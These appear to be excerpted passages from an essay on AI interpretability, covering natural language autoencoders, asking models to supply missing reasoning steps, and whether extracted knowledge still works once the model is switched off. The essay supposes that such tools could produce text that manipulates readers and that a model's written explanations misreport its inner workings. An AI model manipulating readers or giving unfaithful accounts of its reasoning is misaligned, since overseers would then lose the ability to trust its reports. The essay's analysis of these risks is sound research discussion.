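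Translating activations into text makes the distinction less clear. In the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a modified copy of the model under study writes the descriptions that people read. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction, not persuasion, which gives some protection. But the method still produces text, and one attraction of a microscope was that it would not produce text that could manipulate its readers.

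*Automated Interp Research Agenda* (2026) argues that the difficulty of interpreting neurons and SAE features may be a reason to query and edit models in ordinary language. But it also warns that a model's explanations, including its written reasoning, are not reliable evidence of what happens inside it.

How much this matters again depends on the claim. If the model generates a missing step and an experiment confirms it, people can use the step without trusting the model. The risk is greater when an error would be hard to detect, or when someone could design a false step to pass the available tests. Asking the model can't help establish that nothing important was missed, because its answer is only as trustworthy as the model.

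A practical test of whether people have replaced deployment is whether they can still use what they learned after they switch the model off. Goodfire's classifier for Alzheimer's disease can diagnose the next patient without Pleiades. A chemist who gets a complete method of synthesis by asking a model 200 questions in an isolated laboratory can then use that method without the model. But if doctors have to consult the model about every patient the extracted rules don't cover, they have deployed it for those patients, whose cases may be the most difficult.

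Keeping a model in the laboratory doesn't make it harmless either, since some of the incidents Lindsey lists happened during cybersecurity tests. But people can record a model's activations and ask it about a missing step without giving it internet access or tools, so those who fill gaps this way can avoid much of the risk of letting a model act. They might still believe a wrong answer, and that risk grows with the number of gaps they ask the model to fill with answers they can't test.
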